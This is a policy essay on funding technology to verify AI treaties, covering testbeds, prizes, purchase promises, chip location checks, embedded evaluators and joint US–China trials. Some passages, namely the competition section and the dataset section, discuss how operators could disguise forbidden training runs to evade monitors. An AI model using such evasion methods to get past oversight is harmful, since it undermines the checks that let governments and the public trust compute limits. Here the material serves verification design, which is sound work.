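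The consortium would also set up hardware testbeds, which are clusters of AI chips that researchers can tamper with and break. A modern AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack can cost over $3 million, so a small engineering firm can't afford to test its network tap on the machines a treaty would cover. A good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, but AI companies could donate much of the equipment.

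Once the parts worked, the consortium would coordinate a pilot data centre whose operator could prove what its chips had run. Fist and colleagues do not estimate the pilot's cost. They cite a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small data centre that can keep out spies, but the pilot would be a different kind of building, because some verification equipment gives spies more ways in. They expect that getting the design right will take several pilots, and they want American intelligence agencies to try to defeat each one.

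Two research agencies would support work that is too far from the market for companies to fund. The Pentagon's DARPA would pay for complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would pay for the underlying science. The NSF has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for independent research teams, so it wouldn't need new money from Congress.

The plan's weakest point is its proposed leader, a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the office gets $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Fist and colleagues want it to have at least $84 million. They accept that philanthropists could set up the consortium alone, but think rival companies will cooperate closely only if the government leads. Starting with private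 money would probably be safer, and the office could join once it has a permanent head and enough funding.

Much larger sums are available for science in general. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists pledges from eleven companies, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI, to a government programme that applies AI to research in energy, health, space and other fields. One per cent of those pledges would be worth $24 million, about the price of a prototyping cluster.

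### Vela Uniform

The United States has previously funded verification research ahead of a treaty. In 1959 the agency that later became DARPA started Project Vela, and one part of it, Vela Uniform, funded research to help seismologists tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. American funding for seismology rose about thirtyfold in two years. The money helped build a worldwide network of about 120 identical seismic stations, and earth scientists later used the stations' records to confirm the theory of plate tectonics.

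A treaty limiting underground tests took much longer. The 1963 test ban left them out, and the United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree to limit their size until 1974. Fist and colleagues describe Vela as a project to verify the 1963 treaty. That description fits Vela's satellites better than its seismology, since the first two satellites were launched a week after the treaty came into force.

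Vela is therefore good evidence that a government can build up a small field within a few years and that the research can be useful without a treaty. It is much weaker evidence that better tools lead to an agreement, and supporters of AI limits may not have fifteen years to wait for one.

In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Fist gives another example, CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured missiles leaving a Soviet factory. He credits it with making the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible, but it didn't start work until 1990, more than two years after the two governments signed. They had to agree on a method before signing, but could finish the equipment afterwards. An AI agreement might likewise need only tested designs at first, as long as early inspections could rely on simpler methods.

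### Prizes

A prize works best when a funder can state a problem exactly but doesn't know who will solve it. US law already lets federal agencies run such competitions with private money. Fist and colleagues point to ZPrize, a series of industry-funded competitions that paid more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speed-ups ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, and one category reached 150-fold. Winners had to publish their code.

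Similar gains would reduce the computation needed to prove what an AI model produced. A 2.3-fold improvement would cut FlashProve's computation from about 72 times that of a normal run to about 31 times, and an 11.3-fold improvement would cut it to about 6 times. However, the ZPrize entrants worked on narrower problems, so a whole proof might speed up less.

A prize would also suit the problem of recognising AI training from electrical measurements. Fist and colleagues think classifying undisguised workloads may be trivial, so the prize should go to methods that still work when the operator disguises the workload. The tests would have to include disguises that entrants haven't been told about, or entrants would build detectors that recognise only the ones they know.

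They also propose a harder competition between teams, each with its own cluster using less than a megawatt. The teams would sign mock agreements, for example to run inference but no training. One prize would go to a team that broke an agreement without getting caught, and another to a team that proved a rival had cheated. Buyers who can't tell a secure device from an insecure one could then see which devices withstood the attacks. A separate panel would look for attacks the teams couldn't try, such as blackmailing an employee. Even so, no competition would match the effort a great power's intelligence agency would make against a real treaty.

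### Promising to buy

With an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product that meets a stated specification before anyone has made it. In the earlier example, the tool has a 50 per cent chance of working, and a working tool would earn $100 million on average from a possible agreement. To cover the $200 million cost of development, the promised purchase P must satisfy

0.5 × (P + $100 million) = $200 million,

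so P is $300 million. The government has a 50 per cent chance of paying it, which makes the expected cost $150 million. A grant of $150 million would help the company just as much, but taxpayers would lose the money if the tool failed.

The company also has to believe the promise. If it sees a one-in-three chance that a later government will refuse to pay, P rises to $450 million. A binding contract, with the money held by a third party, would cost less than a larger promise and would reduce the hold-up problem by fixing the price in advance.

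Vaccines provide the best evidence on promises to buy a product before it is ready. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Manufacturers received about $7 for some early doses and agreed to sell the rest for no more than $3.50. The vaccines had reached more than 150 million children by 2020, but manufacturers were close to finishing them when the promise was made, so the money probably did more to expand factories than to pay for discoveries. In July 2020 the American government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine if regulators authorised it, which they did that December. Pfizer could also expect to sell many more doses elsewhere.

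A less successful case is closer to treaty equipment, because the government was almost the only customer. In 2004 the United States promised a small company, VaxGen, $877.5 million for a new anthrax vaccine, payable on delivery. VaxGen fell behind schedule, and the government cancelled the contract two years later. The terms protected taxpayers, but the country still had no new vaccine. Small companies that build verification tools may need a grant as well as a promise to buy their products. If the government paid $120 million of the development cost in advance, it would only need to promise to buy $60 million worth of the tool.

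A tool for enforcing a treaty is harder to specify than a vaccine. Regulators could ask for a Covid-19 vaccine that prevented at least half of cases in a trial. Unlike a virus, a government can study a network tap for years to find ways to evade it, so a requirement that the tap miss fewer than 5 per cent of hidden training runs would mean little unless the buyer also specified the chips, the methods of disguise and the attacker's skill. Those chips might be obsolete by the time the tap was ready.

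The tool also has to satisfy a foreign government. If a working tool had only a 50 per cent chance of acceptance in both Washington and Beijing, and the company earned nothing without that acceptance, the company would be paid only a quarter of the time and P would have to be $700 million. Purchase promises therefore make more sense for parts that engineers can test fairly completely, such as one-way links and tamper-evident enclosures, than for AI inspectors.

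Governments could recover some of the money. Fist and colleagues describe a $2.5 billion Energy Department programme that has supported nearly 1,000 miles of new power lines by committing to buy capacity on them. The department can resell that capacity. A government that had bought network taps could likewise sell them to data-centre owners after an international agreement, unless the taps had become obsolete.

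### Location checks on exported chips

A law can create customers for verification tools without waiting for a treaty. The Chip Security Act would do this for location checks. As introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require them on advanced chips. In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed a version with a one-year deadline. The department could choose among visits to data centres, signed statements from trusted companies and signals from the chips themselves. The amendment would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using it.

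The act wasn't yet law in early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman who had to approve it had agreed to include it in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The chip industry's trade association has called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do them. On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its location software, which had been optional. The prospect of a law may already have created some demand.

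In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, makes two useful criticisms of an earlier draft of the act. The draft requires "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so an owner who knew the date could bring smuggled chips back for the visit. It also makes the record of chips optional, although inspectors under a later treaty would need one. Both problems would be easy to fix.

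In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman warns that buyers may avoid American chips. He voted for strict export rules on satellites in 1998, and foreign manufacturers then began to advertise satellites with no American parts. The risk seems modest while AI chips are scarce, but it will grow as Chinese chips improve. The June version would let the department waive the checks if they burden American companies too much.

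The act would do less for trust between rivals. It exempts chips inside the United States, the ones Chinese inspectors would most want to count. China objected in July, when Congress moved to add the act and two related bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A treaty could use the same technology, but both sides would have to accept it.

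### Audits, evaluators and government purchases

AI companies have started to accept outside scrutiny. Companies that signed the voluntary White House accord are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither deadline is enforceable in court.

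Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object to the redactions in public. The team can't see customer data or the architecture of Anthropic's models. These limits may be acceptable for judging risks, but an inspector checking a ban on new training methods would probably need to see the architecture.

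OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only finished models can't find dangers that arise earlier in development. Apollo earns its income from external testing, but the argument is sound. It also applies to treaties, because a forbidden training run could do harm before any release. Evaluators who read a laboratory's internal records learn which records reveal a project's purpose, so they could help write test cases for an AI inspector.

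For now, AI companies choose their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If a small levy on all developers paid for the body, an evaluator could write a harsh report without losing its next contract.

Current laws require less than this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make large developers publish plans for managing serious risks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would add confidential reports on the dangers of models that companies use internally and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, according to Fist and colleagues. Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a revised outline from November would generally leave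 states free to enforce laws that are at least as protective. The bill's reports would give inspectors more records to compare but create few sales for companies that make taps or sensors.

Government purchasing could encourage companies to build these tools. American agencies already buy cloud services that meet a common security standard, FedRAMP, and cloud companies built special data centres to win that business. A government could give preference to AI services whose providers can prove which model produced an answer and where it ran. The main risk is that a company may again set up separate facilities for government customers, making a small part of its hardware verifiable and leaving its training clusters unchanged.

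### Steering AI towards inspection

Forethought argues that people can speed up a use of AI by supplying whatever it lacks, such as data, tests, computing power or users who are ready to adopt it. The gain might be only weeks or months for obviously profitable applications, but longer for those the market neglects. One country can speed up a useful application alone, whereas slowing a dangerous capability may need wide agreement.

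For treaty tools, the most useful dataset would probably contain disguised violations. It could include images of data centres built to look like warehouses, electrical records of training disguised as inference, and fictional research projects with a forbidden experiment hidden among permitted ones. A benchmark would score each tool on how many violations it missed and how many innocent cases it flagged. Developers tend to improve whatever a benchmark measures, so one that counted only detections would produce tools that raise too many false alarms. The organisers would also have to keep some cases secret, because a cheat could test its disguises on published ones.

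This work needs little computing power by the standards of AI companies. At $2 an hour for each H100, the $24 million mentioned above would rent about 1,370 of them for a year. Companies could reserve that much for verification research, and they have already pledged far more to general science. A written commitment would be useful because a company in a race will be tempted to use every spare chip for its next model.

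Inspectors could also get new models before the public does. Governments and some software companies already use early access to find and repair security flaws before attackers have the same tools. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's cybersecurity ability doubles about every five months. If inspection skills improved at the same rate, a 30-day head start would give inspectors only about a 15 per cent advantage in capability. Early access would cost little, but it would help mainly against smaller violators, because one with its own frontier model wouldn't need to wait for a release.

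### Trials between rivals

Money alone can't make China trust an American device. In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. The two governments went further in 1988, when Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion in Nevada in August and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan in September.

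The Americans had preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and measure how quickly the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets had preferred seismology. They tried both methods at both sites. In 1990 they signed new verification rules that allowed both, and their 1974 limit on underground tests finally came into force. The experiment and better relations between the governments both helped.

An AI version could use a cluster of 64 chips in each country, running models that anyone can download. The chips for each cluster would cost about $2 million. On some days the host would serve only permitted requests, and on others it would secretly train a model. The visitors would bring their own sensors and taps and have to identify the training days. If they caught all of 30 hidden runs, they could be 95 per cent confident of missing no more than about one in ten under the same conditions. The Chinese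 cluster should use Chinese chips, because a tool that worked only on Nvidia's would be of little use in China, where Huawei alone shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall.

The two countries could safely share research that helps them check equipment but doesn't make their own models or data centres easier to attack. That includes ways of hashing traffic, rules for random sampling, designs for optical splitters and seals, software that reproduces rounding errors, and measurements of false alarms on open models. They shouldn't share frontier training code, the locations of sensitive sites or details of how they protect model weights. Each side would keep its best attacks secret, so a device could pass the joint trial and still have flaws that only one government knew about.

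Fist and colleagues recommend using the existing American–Chinese dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept. They admit that an American-led consortium might make other governments trust its tools less, but think speed matters more. Putting speed ahead of trust is reasonable for early prototypes, which engineers can still change, but would be a mistake for the final design. If Chinese engineers saw that design only once it was finished, their government might reject years of good work.

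### Limits on surveillance at home

Forethought warns that tools for coordination could help small groups gain and keep power. Software that matches customs records, company registers and job advertisements to find a hidden data centre could also build files on a government's critics. Public funders can reduce this danger by paying for tools that observe chips and buildings, but not for tools that follow individuals. Some leads would be lost without tools that follow individuals, but people who fear constant monitoring are also less likely to report a hidden site.

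A chip registry should cover only data-centre hardware, as in the June version of the Chip Security Act, which excludes chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. That version also doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, so the location system wouldn't by itself let the government turn off a critic's computers. Lawmakers could add rules that require police to get a court order before searching the registry, require an independent body to review every search, and end the system after five years unless lawmakers renew it. Whistleblowers should be able to report to someone outside the agency that runs the registry.

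### What to do first

The costs in the table are rough and include only the first stage of each policy.

| Policy | Problem it addresses | Public cost | First results | Best evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium and testbeds | No market before an agreement | Tens of millions of dollars | Months | Vela Uniform | Weak leadership |
| Pilot verifiable data centre | Nobody knows whether the parts work together | Perhaps tens of millions | Years | None at this scale | Building it before the parts are secure |
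| Prizes | Buyers can't tell which tools are good | A few million | About a year | ZPrize | Entrants solve only the stated problem |
| Purchase promises | No market, and buyers who force down prices | $300 million if the tool works | Years | Vaccines | A bad specification |
| Chip location checks | Owners have little reason to pay | Small; companies pay most of it | A year after the law passes | Nvidia's software | Buyers choose other chips |
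| Audits and evaluators | Outsiders can't see what companies do | Small; companies pay | Already under way | METR's access to Anthropic | Companies choose their examiners |
| Datasets and reserved compute | AI developers follow commercial demand | A few million, plus donated chips | Months | General experience with benchmarks | Cheats learn from the data |
| Joint trials | Rivals don't trust each other's tools | A few million | A year or two | The 1988 experiment | Leaks, or false confidence |

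The chip record should probably come first because it is cheap, the Chip Security Act would allow it, and each chip that leaves a factory without a record is harder to find later. Congress should require the record and some unannounced inspections. The record would benefit American agencies even if China never signed an agreement.

Governments and philanthropists should fund the testbeds, datasets and smaller prizes at the same time. Together these might cost less than $100 million, and the research could support several kinds of agreement. It would also show which devices fail under attack before anyone spends much more.

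A joint trial with China should start as soon as there are prototypes worth testing, even if an agreement still looks unlikely. A trial is the quickest way to learn which designs Beijing would reject, which could save far more than the trial costs. If the two governments won't hold one, private scientists could begin, as they did in 1986.

The pilot data centre should wait until its main parts have survived serious attacks. A government should make large purchase promises last, because it can't write a good specification until the trials have shown what works and what a rival will accept. But if a treaty became much more likely, it would be worth making those promises earlier, because wasting a few hundred million dollars on the wrong device would be better than having none ready.
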